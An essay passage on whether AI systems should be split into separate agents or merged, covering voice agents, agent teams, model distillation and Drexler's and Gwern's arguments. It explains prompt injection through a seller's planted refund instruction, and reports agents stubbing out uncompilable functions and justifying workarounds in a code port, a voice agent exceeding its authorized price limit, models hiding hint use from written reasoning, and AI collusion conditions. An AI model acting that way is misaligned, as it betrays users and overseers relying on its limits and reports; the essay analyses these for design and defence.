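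The boundary also lets OpenAI improve the reasoning model without retraining the voice. Outside developers can choose their own reasoning model, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). They might use the inexpensive Luna for appointments and the stronger Astra for complicated complaints. The voice layer costs $0.05 a minute with either model.

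Merging the voice models made it harder to divide a conversation into messages. In the old chain, every turn was a text message. GPT-Live handles continuous speech in which people talk over each other, but ChatGPT's screen, its analytics and parts of its safety system still need separate messages. A server now has to work out the turns from timing and partial transcripts, and it may revise the newest message as more speech arrives.

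Many other products still use chains. *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems*, a February 2026 paper, says most practical systems do, because their parts are easy to combine and replace. A program can also correct the text between stages, which *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) describes as more reliable than an end-to-end system. Some companies have switched to end-to-end systems anyway. One that handles conversations with patients told OpenAI that dropping its chain had removed 23,000 lines of code, though OpenAI chose which customers to quote.

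### Haggling over freight

An experiment by a freight company shows more clearly what merging changes. For *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) built three voice agents to negotiate prices with truckers in Spanish. Two were chains with the same speech recognizer, language model and synthetic voice, but one ran on the Pipecat software framework and the other on LiveKit. The third used GPT-Live, which passed its tool calls to the same language model the chains used. In 77 calls to each agent, a program played the same recorded trucker and timed the answers from the listener's side. Another 15 calls to each agent tested what happened when the trucker spoke over it.

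| | Pipecat chain | LiveKit chain | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait for an answer | 2.62 s | 3.09 s | 2.44 s |
| The same when no tool was needed | 1.81 s | 2.11 s | 2.15 s |
| Error rate for all words | 6.0% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| Error rate for amounts of money | 13.0% | 12.6% | 2.9% |
| Deals registered without the trucker's acceptance | 5 of 12 | 7 of 13 | 1 of 10 |

GPT-Live was only 0.17 seconds faster than the Pipecat chain, a difference that could be chance. The network and OpenAI's service accounted for about 1.4 seconds of GPT-Live's typical wait. Pipecat had an advantage because it ran on the same computer as the test program, while LiveKit's audio travelled to a distant server and back. Calling a tool added about a second in every design, more than the difference between any two designs.

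Accuracy differed much more. In one recording, the trucker says he wants eighteen thousand pesos, then corrects himself to eighteen thousand five hundred. The chains' recognizer usually dropped the "five hundred", and the language model had no way to recover it. Among the replies that revealed which amount the agent had understood, the chains got it wrong in 11 of 12 and GPT-Live in none of 7.

The chains also tended to treat a passing "ok" as an answer. In one call, a trucker who had asked for 18,000 pesos said "ok" as the agent was starting to make an offer, and the agent immediately registered a deal at 16,500.

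But GPT-Live more often made promises that its tools had not confirmed. The agents could offer only extras from an authorized list, such as priority on a later route, and had to record each one with a tool. GPT-Live promised at least one extra that the tool had not recorded in 61 of its 77 calls, compared with 16 and 20 for the chains. In one call it offered 24,000 pesos, well above the secret maximum of 21,000, after the tool had rejected its earlier attempts. A voice model that talks while it waits can promise something before the check has finished. Developers could make it wait, but they would lose some of the responsiveness they wanted.

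These results come from one speaker's recordings and each product's default settings, and Popoca Moran and colleagues did not test the counts of deals and extras for statistical significance.

Chains are also getting faster without merging. In *Endpoint Anticipation for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue*, Udupa, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict when a speaker is about to finish, so later stages can start early. This cut the delay by about half a second but increased speculative computing by 28%, because some early starts are wasted. In *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026), a chain with overlapping stages produced its first sound in about 0.76 seconds, compared with 0.70 for a single speech model. The case for merging voice models now depends more on the information a chain loses than on speed.

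### Driving

Self-driving software traditionally had separate components to detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path. According to Tesla's release notes, version 12 of its driver-assistance software, which reached customers in early 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code with a single end-to-end neural network for driving on city streets.

In a chain, engineers decide in advance what the vision component will report. If it reports a pedestrian's position but not that she is looking at her phone, the planner can't allow for her distraction. An end-to-end model can learn to use any detail that improves its driving, but engineers have no list of detected objects to check when it makes a mistake.

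Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has kept more of the structure. In December 2025 it described a large model that learns end to end but still produces explicit descriptions of the road and the objects on it. A separate layer in the car checks the path the model proposes. The descriptions roughly correspond to the interfaces in a modular monolith, and the check adds protection where a mistake could kill someone.

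Waymo may have kept the extra check because it had no human driver to correct its software, as Tesla did, and would be held responsible for a crash. But the companies also differ in their sensors and histories.

### Tools and cheaper models

Most AI agents hand some of their work to ordinary programs called tools. The model writes a request, such as a search or a price check, and the tool carries it out and returns the result. A narrow tool is probably the part of today's AI products most like a conventional service, because developers can test it, restrict it and record every call.

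Some developers prefer broad tools. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) reports a session with Walden Yan, co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. He prefers to give an agent a few universal tools, especially the command line, which lets it do almost anything on a computer. Developers then don't have to build dozens of special connections, but they must secure a very wide interface.

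Price is a strong reason to divide work between large and small models. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, list prices of $20 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.20 for the smaller Luna, or 6% as much. If a router sent 80% of requests to Luna and the rest to Sol, and the answers were equally long, the output would cost

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.06 ≈ 0.25

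of what it would cost to use Sol for everything. If Sol then had to redo a tenth of Luna's answers, the figure would rise to about 0.33. ChatGPT adopted this kind of routing with GPT-5 in August 2025, sending easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower reasoning model.

Routing whole requests is simpler than dividing one job between strong and weak models. When Lyu and colleagues let a Sol agent delegate parts of a programming task to the weaker Luna, the programs passed about two percentage points fewer tests than those Sol wrote alone, and cost more to produce. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway and D'souza, 2026) found that using cheap models to help a strong lead agent with planning gave nearly half the benefit of an all-strong team for 14% of the extra cost, but using them to write the code made the results worse.

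Large and small general models differ more in price and ability than in purpose, so routing between them gives developers few of the safeguards that Drexler expected from specialized services.

### The argument between Anthropic and Cognition

In June 2025 Anthropic and Cognition published opposite advice about multi-agent systems within a day or so of each other.

Anthropic described its research feature, in which a lead agent plans an investigation and starts several subagents. Each subagent searches the web in its own context and reports to the lead agent, which combines the findings. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test.

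The multi-agent system also used far more computing. Anthropic estimated that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. The number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so a team of agents may do better than one agent simply because it uses nearly four times as many tokens. Anthropic also warned that most programming tasks have fewer parts that agents can work on in parallel than research tasks do.

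Yan's objection came from programming. In his example, a lead agent divides the game Flappy Bird between two subagents. One builds a background that looks like a Mario game, and the other draws a bird that doesn't match it. Both follow their instructions, but the instructions leave out details that neither subagent knows the other needs.

Passing the full history to every subagent helps, but agents working at the same time still make small decisions that conflict, such as which style or library to use. Parnas's index program avoided this by giving each important design decision to one module. A lead agent can assign decisions this way only if it thinks of them in advance.

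Yan therefore recommended one agent that works through a task in order. The agent's history eventually gets too long for the model, so Cognition trained a separate model to summarize it. Yan accepted subagents that only read files and report back, as Claude Code's did at the time. By late 2026, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex also let subagents write code in parallel.

### How agent teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure in records from seven multi-agent frameworks. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares from an early version of the study, which used just over 200 records. Faults in how the system specified the task made up 42% of failures, misunderstandings between agents 37%, and poor checking of the result 21%.

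Only the misunderstandings require more than one agent. A single agent can also work from a bad specification or stop before checking its answer, so merging the agents would not necessarily prevent most of these failures. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, Meiklejohn (2026) notes that adding a check against the overall goal improved results by 15.6% while the work was still divided among agents.

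Meiklejohn also points out that every framework failed on between 41% and 87% of its tasks. Without a direct comparison, those figures don't show that a single agent would have done better.

### One agent and several on the same tasks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. Agents in a team work independently, report to an orchestrator, debate with one another, or both report and debate. The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 configurations, with the same tools and the same limit on total reasoning rounds. The table gives the average change from a single agent's score.

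| Task | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis suited teams of agents because different agents could examine news and company filings at the same time. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team split the same task by giving one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although the agent making the object could instantly access both.

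Teams of agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. If that threshold holds, better models will make teams less useful on any given task, though people will also attempt harder ones. The researchers' statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in performance, so the threshold is a rough guide.

They also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, and agents with an orchestrator 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high as with one agent.

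### Equal budgets for thinking

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model produces while working out its answer. A limit on rounds doesn't ensure that both do the same amount of thinking. The study tested five kinds of team on questions that required several linked facts.

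With 1,000 thinking tokens, a single agent answered 41.8% of the questions correctly, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. The teams averaged between 33.3% and 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the best teams scored 42.3%, almost matching the single agent's 42.6%. Teams did better only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that agents in a team write from *C*. The messages can't contain more information about the answer than the material they came from:

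*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Here *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The inequality shows that an ideal reader would never do worse with the original material than with the messages. Real models are not ideal readers, and a good summary can help a model that gets lost in a long document. A team that worked in steps clearly did better than a single agent when the researchers replaced 70% of the words in the context with random ones, but the single agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences.

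A fair comparison should also let the single agent try more than once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine earlier studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten one attempt by a single agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts. On average, teams were 4.2 percentage points less accurate than single agents allowed several attempts.

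One of the nine studies shows why. Choi and colleagues asked five agents a set of questions and then had them debate. A simple vote among the agents' first answers was right 74.7% of the time. The debate used extra tokens and was right 71.5% of the time, so it seemed to help only when compared with a single agent, which was right 67.0% of the time.

The extra tokens add up quickly because agents have to read one another's answers. Suppose *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, and in each round after the first, every agent reads the others' latest answers. If *r* is the share of tokens that an answer takes up in an ordinary attempt, the debate uses as many tokens as

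*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

separate attempts. For five agents, two rounds and *r* = 0.5, that is 10 + 10 = 20 attempts. A team would have to do better than a vote among 20 answers before anyone could credit the discussion.

Discussion can add information only if the agents start with different evidence, share it, and use it. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave debating agents different pieces of a puzzle, they did worse than random guessing among the four options. The experiment used one openly available model, and stronger models might cooperate better.

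### Teams of programmers

The most recent comparisons are about programming, where agents can now work for hours. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) found that single agents reviewed code about as well as teams, and sometimes better. Samway and D'souza did get better programs from teams on long tasks, but at three to seven times the cost.

Lyu and colleagues asked agents to build whole programs and scored them with tests the agents could not see. On randomly chosen tasks, letting an agent start copies of itself raised the share of tests passed by one to five percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. Two runs of the same design on the same task differed by about seven percentage points, so an agent with copies would often score lower than a single agent if a user compared one run of each. At equal cost, the single agent did as well as the agent with copies or better.

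Teams helped more on hard tasks, but less with each new model.

| Model | Single agent's score on 16 hard tasks | Gain from a team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 8.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | 6.0 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | 2.8 points |

Much of the early gain seems to have come from extra checking. The agents could run a finished copy of the program they were rebuilding, but a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent tended to stop as soon as its own few tests passed. Adding one sentence that told it to explore the finished program first and check its work against what it found raised its score by 6.7 points. That sentence increased the cost by half, while using a team nearly quadrupled it. GPT-6.1 Sol already worked much longer before stopping, and the added sentence didn't help it.

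Subagents also start with an empty context, which can help when a long-running agent keeps making small changes to the same code. Restarting a single agent can give the same benefit without a team. When Lyu and colleagues cleared an agent's context every three hours, the agent initially improved its program faster than one that kept its history. After the restart, it gained about as much as a new team did for the same money.

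Teams kept an advantage on one of three very long tasks, rebuilding a program that displays differences between files. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent wrote all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team divided its code among 22 files and scored higher at equal cost. On another task, building a compiler, the single agent did better. Newer models also divide their code more when working alone. Across the three tasks, the median program had one file when a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent wrote it and 21 files when a single GPT-6.1 Sol agent did.

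## Where the comparison between software and AI fails

Unlike programmers who merge two services, developers who merge two AI models can't expect each one to keep doing its job as before. AI differs from ordinary software in at least five other ways that affect whether a system stays divided. Some of these differences favor keeping it divided, and others favor merging it.

### Merging changes what a model can do

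Segment's code for each destination did the same work after the merger as before it. To merge AI models, however, developers have to train one model to do all the jobs, and training it on one job may make it better (transfer) or worse (interference) at another.

Interference is a practical problem. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model for programming, describes a "see-saw effect" in which improving the model in one subject may make it worse in another. According to *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026), an image model trained on mixed tasks did well on all of them but fell short of the best possible results on some.

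Some developers therefore train specialists first and merge them afterwards. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate experts in subjects such as mathematics, programming and following instructions, which then taught a single general model. The method is called on-policy distillation:

1. Developers copy a starting model several times and train each copy in one subject.
2. The general model, called the student, writes its own answer to a question.
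3. At each point in that answer, the specialist in the subject calculates how likely each possible next token is.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities closer to the specialist's.

The student gives token *v* probability *p*(*v*), and the specialist gives it *q*(*v*). Training reduces the sum of *p*(*v*) log(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)) over all tokens, which is zero only when the student and the specialist give every token the same probability.

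In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) merged six specialist models at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. They compared distillation with simpler methods, such as averaging the models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

| Model | Business tasks with tools | General reasoning | Perception | Average of six subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.9 | 75.3 | 59.3 | 70.1 |
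| Each specialist in its own subject | 74.6 | 79.2 | 61.6 | 73.7 |
| Averaged weights | 71.9 | 74.4 | 60.1 | 71.0 |
| Distilled model | 74.3 | 78.9 | 62.9 | 73.6 |

The distilled model kept 97% of the specialists' average gain and outperformed the perception specialist at perception. Averaging the specialists' weights made the model worse at reasoning and tool use than it was before specialist training.

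Averaging worked much better in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), where it matched the score that the base model reached after 200 rounds of distillation. A short distillation after averaging improved results in all five subjects. The difference probably comes from how far the specialists had moved from their starting point. Liang's team had trained theirs heavily, and they say that merging is fairly easy when specialists stay close to the original.

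The 97% is a share of a gain of only about 3.6 points, and the company hasn't disclosed its tests for four of the six subjects. Even so, the result makes merging more attractive for models than for programs. The distilled model is the same size as each specialist, with about 35 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, it needs 70 GB of memory, while six specialists would need 420 GB. When programmers merge six services, they remove the overhead between the services but still have to run all six sets of code.

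### Messages in ordinary language

A software interface can require a price to be a whole number of pence and reject anything else. But AI agents often send each other instructions in English, which can be ambiguous even when they are complete.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used a large group of AI agents to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. At one stage he wanted the compiler to accept all the parts, and the agents took this to mean that they could replace any function that didn't compile with an empty one. He changed the instructions, and within a few hours the problem had stopped.

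Instructions were less effective at keeping the agents out of each other's way. Agents working in the same folders undid one another's changes until Sumner banned the commands responsible. Some of Bun's tests use up all the network connections a machine allows or start about 10,000 processes, so he wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'" for them. He had the operating system limit each test's memory and processor use, although the machine still crashed several times. Written instructions are easy to add, but he needed limits enforced by the operating system where a mistake could stop all the work.

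Attackers can also use language to cross a boundary. Suppose a dishonest seller adds a sentence to a kettle's description telling any AI assistant to refund the last order. An ordinary program would only display the sentence. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, and may follow an instruction in the data. Engineers call this prompt injection. Databases had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by sending commands and data separately, but training a model to ignore instructions in its data is less reliable.

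In line with least privilege, the shop could let one agent read the descriptions and another make refunds. That helps little if the first agent sends the second a summary in English, because the summary may still contain the seller's instruction. It helps much more if the first agent can only send one of eight product categories. Such a message carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the most the seller can do through it is make the first agent choose the wrong category.

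But a message that short also leaves out nearly everything an honest seller wrote. Developers of AI systems face a harder choice than programmers do, because narrow messages make dividing the work safer but free text makes it more useful. Separate agents are better suited to jobs with short, predictable answers, and a single agent to jobs that depend on details nobody can list in advance.

### The overhead is mostly reading

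A network call adds almost nothing to the 10 seconds a model may take to answer, so merging the programs around a model saves hardly any time.

The larger overhead comes from context. Each time an agent uses a tool, the model goes through everything in its context again before deciding what to do next. Suppose an agent starts with a briefing of *b* tokens and takes *n* steps, each of which adds *a* tokens. In total, it reads

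*nb* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens. With a 20,000-token briefing and 50 steps of 1,000 tokens each, that is about 2.2 million. Five agents that each had the same briefing and took 10 of the steps would read about 1.2 million, because none of them would carry the history of the other 40. If each agent had to read all the work done before it started, the total would be 2.2 million again.

Dividing a task can therefore reduce this overhead, as long as the parts don't need each other's history. If they do, the developers must either accept the extra reading or leave something out, which may make the results worse, as it did when the freight company's speech recognizer dropped part of a price.

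In the Bun port, agents read about 78 billion tokens and wrote 690 million, or roughly 113 read for each one written. For about 72 billion of the tokens read, the system could reuse stored calculations from an earlier reading, which takes much less computation than starting again. This reduces the penalty for a long shared history, and so favors keeping a task in one context.

An extra call to a model is slow even within a single service. A company that wants a faster system would therefore gain more by dropping a critic than by merging it into the same service as the model it checks.

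### One model in every role

The teams behind two microservices usually write different code, so they tend to make different mistakes. An AI company, however, can use one general model for both services. Drexler pointed out that centralized learning spreads the cost of training over every system that uses the result. This gives companies a strong economic reason to share a model, even if the services run separately.

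Sharing a model weakens services' ability to check each other. Drexler listed conditions that help AI systems collude, including having few systems, similar histories and objectives, and repeated decisions that they can all observe. He wanted many different systems, each making one decision with no memory of earlier ones. Developers who use a single model can still erase its memory and limit what each copy sees, but the copies have the same training.

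They can also make the same mistakes without colluding. Suppose two reviewers each miss a fraction *p* of all bugs, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*. Together they miss

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors, and their misses are independent, both miss only 1% of errors. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, both miss 5.5%, and with a correlation of 1 the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

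In the Bun port, the same model wrote and reviewed the code. Sumner assigned each author at least two reviewers with separate contexts. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, they noticed that code which compiled and looked plausible would release memory while another library was still using it. Separate contexts were evidently useful even though the reviewers shared the author's weights.

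Sumner reports 19 known regressions that the reviewers missed, where something worked before the port and broke after it. Most came from code that looked the same in Zig and Rust but behaved differently. In one case, a line both checked a result and did necessary work, but Rust removes that kind of check from the finished program, along with any work inside it. It isn't clear whether a different model would have caught these regressions, because they may have been hard for any model to find.

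Bun's existing tests gave the port another check that didn't depend on the model. They made more than a million checks on the program's behavior. They were written in TypeScript and worked whatever language Bun itself was written in. A company that uses one model throughout can get some independence by testing the model's work with conventional software. The company will probably have many separate agents because they are easy to set up, but their separation will protect it less than their number suggests.

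### No compiler for trained weights

When programmers merged Istio's functions, they kept the separate interfaces in the code. Programmers can also add boundaries to a program that had few. Bun's Zig code compiled as a single unit, but Sumner had the agents divide the Rust version into about 100 crates, which the compiler handles separately and which can't depend on each other in a circle. Removing the circular dependencies revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, and the agents worked through them one crate at a time.

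No comparable tool can list the places where a model's reasoning improperly depends on its knowledge of business. A programmer working on a modular monolith can usually improve the search function without making the payment function worse, but training a model in some subjects may weaken it in others. After the main distillation, Liang and colleagues gave their model 10 more rounds of training in subjects where it still lagged. Its general reasoning improved by 2.1 points, while its business understanding fell by 0.8 and its reasoning in a specialized domain by 0.9. Some of these changes may be due to chance. However, the researchers had planned for such losses and used a frozen copy of the model as an extra teacher to limit them.

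Models may develop their own internal divisions. Drexler cites a translation model whose small experts came to specialize in different aspects of grammar and meaning without being assigned those roles. But he warns that putting a complex task into a single black box would "reproduce the task structure inside the box while making its organization opaque".

Specialists trained separately are real modules until they are distilled into a single student model. Developers can test the reasoning specialist alone or replace it. After distillation, no part of the student corresponds to that specialist, and tests of the specialist are only indirect evidence about the student, which may do better or worse. Developers who want boundaries they can enforce have to keep the specialists running as separate models, which takes more memory. Developers lose more modularity when they distill specialists than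 software teams do when they merge processes, which is a reason to keep models separate wherever somebody has to inspect the parts.

Written reasoning might replace some of what is lost. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can read these like a log. But a model can work out its answer in ways it never writes down, much as code in a monolith can bypass an interface. In experiments where researchers planted a hint in the question, models sometimes used the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. Developers can test whether a written step matters by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes.

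If one model passes its reasoning to another as text, the second can use only what the first wrote. The boundary between them is then real, although the text may omit why the first model reached its conclusion. The length of an explanation can also be informative. The agents working on Bun started adding suspiciously long comments to justify their workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

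### Cheaper rewriting

Until recently, a team that chose the wrong architecture might live with it for years. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to translate it. He translated it in 11 days using up to 64 agents at a time, for about $165,000 at list prices.

Sumner began with a three-hour discussion with the model, which helped him write a guide to translating Zig into Rust. The agents tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. They translated everything, fixed the compiler errors, then ran the tests and repaired whatever failed. Sumner spent much of his time looking for recurring problems in the agents' work and changing the instructions that caused them. He merged the new version once it passed the whole test suite on six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted.

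Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used one of the company's models before it was released. But Willison (2026) provides outside evidence that the result works. He looked inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found a version of Bun that was not yet generally available, along with the names of 563 Rust files. Willison quotes Mitchell Hashimoto, who concluded that programming languages used to lock projects in but increasingly don't. Hashimoto thought Bun could move to almost any language in a week or two.

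AI agents might make a system's architecture as easy to change as its programming language. Suppose a company's division into services costs it $20,000 a month more than it saves. Merging the services would pay for itself in 30 months if it took $600,000 of engineers' time, but in just over eight months if agents could do it for $165,000. Many more mergers and splits would then be worth doing. Google's Service Weaver failed partly because teams would have had to rewrite their existing applications to adopt it, which would be a smaller obstacle now.

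The Bun port is weaker evidence about changing architectures than about changing languages, because Sumner deliberately kept the design the same. Bun also runs on each user's own computer, whereas a team that splits up a live online shop has to move its data while customers are buying. Segment had to run its old and new systems side by side. Few companies have tests as thorough as Bun's, and agents can't write code to match requirements that nobody has recorded.

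When software is cheaper to rewrite, its structure follows current costs more closely and keeps fewer divisions from old decisions, whether that means merging or splitting. That could make systems less safe, because a company could remove a protective boundary within weeks of deciding it was too slow. Models are becoming easier to rearrange too. For example, Kuaishou's main distillation took about 42,000 new questions (164 rounds of 256), plus repeats of those the student model had got wrong.

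### Whether competition favors integrated agents

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will remove many of the boundaries that people put around AI. He distinguishes tool AIs, which only give information, from agent AIs, which act on it. A mapping service that suggests a route is a tool, while a car that drives there by itself is an agent.

His economic argument is that people want results, and having a person approve each step delays them. If the person's part takes a share *s* of the total time, even an infinitely fast AI can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/*s*. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for a human can become at most twice as fast. In chess, people working with computers at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes.

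Gwern's second argument, which he considers more important, is that agents will also be more intelligent, because the ability to choose actions helps a system learn. It can decide which examples to study, how long to work on a problem, when to consult a database and what experiment to try next. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned to play at a professional level by predicting human moves, but became better than any human by playing against itself. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions.

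The proof holds only if the agent has learned when not to act, as Gwern notes, and it leaves out the owner's losses if the agent acts wrongly. It also does not show that an agent must be a single model, since an agent can call on many services. The argument does apply to boundaries that fix in advance what a system may look at or do. AI agents that could choose their own steps found faults in microservices more often than agents whose designers had fixed some of the steps.

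Drexler expected the opposite. He argued that customers, companies and armies want particular services, such as a spacecraft design or treatment for a patient, and that no service needs every ability. Separate specialists can learn chemistry and financial management in parallel, and a single system that learned both would gain little because the subjects have little in common.

He agreed that the need for speed would push people to give AI control of missile defenses and financial trades. But he thought people would keep control of long-term strategy, where a few hours' delay matters less. If an AI could make excellent decisions, it could also suggest excellent options and let a person choose.

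One of Drexler's examples now seems to support using one large model. A driving system trained only on roads may not learn how children chase balls, because this is rare on roads but common in playgrounds. Drexler concluded that the car should use a separate component that understands people. The example shows that training should include playgrounds, but developers can also do this by training one large model on both roads and playgrounds. Drexler also expected that building AI from separate parts would produce systems with separate parts, but DeepSeek and Kuaishou trained separate specialists and ended up with one model.

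Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026) credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of services rather than as one independent agent. He was right about how people use AI, but less so about what runs behind those services, which is often the same general model. Gwern's argument better explains why that model is so broad. Gwern also concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once could slow or stop the spread of agents, though he expects the competitive pressure to continue. Chrome keeps sites in separate processes for much the same reasons, and those reasons depend on somebody being held responsible for the damage.
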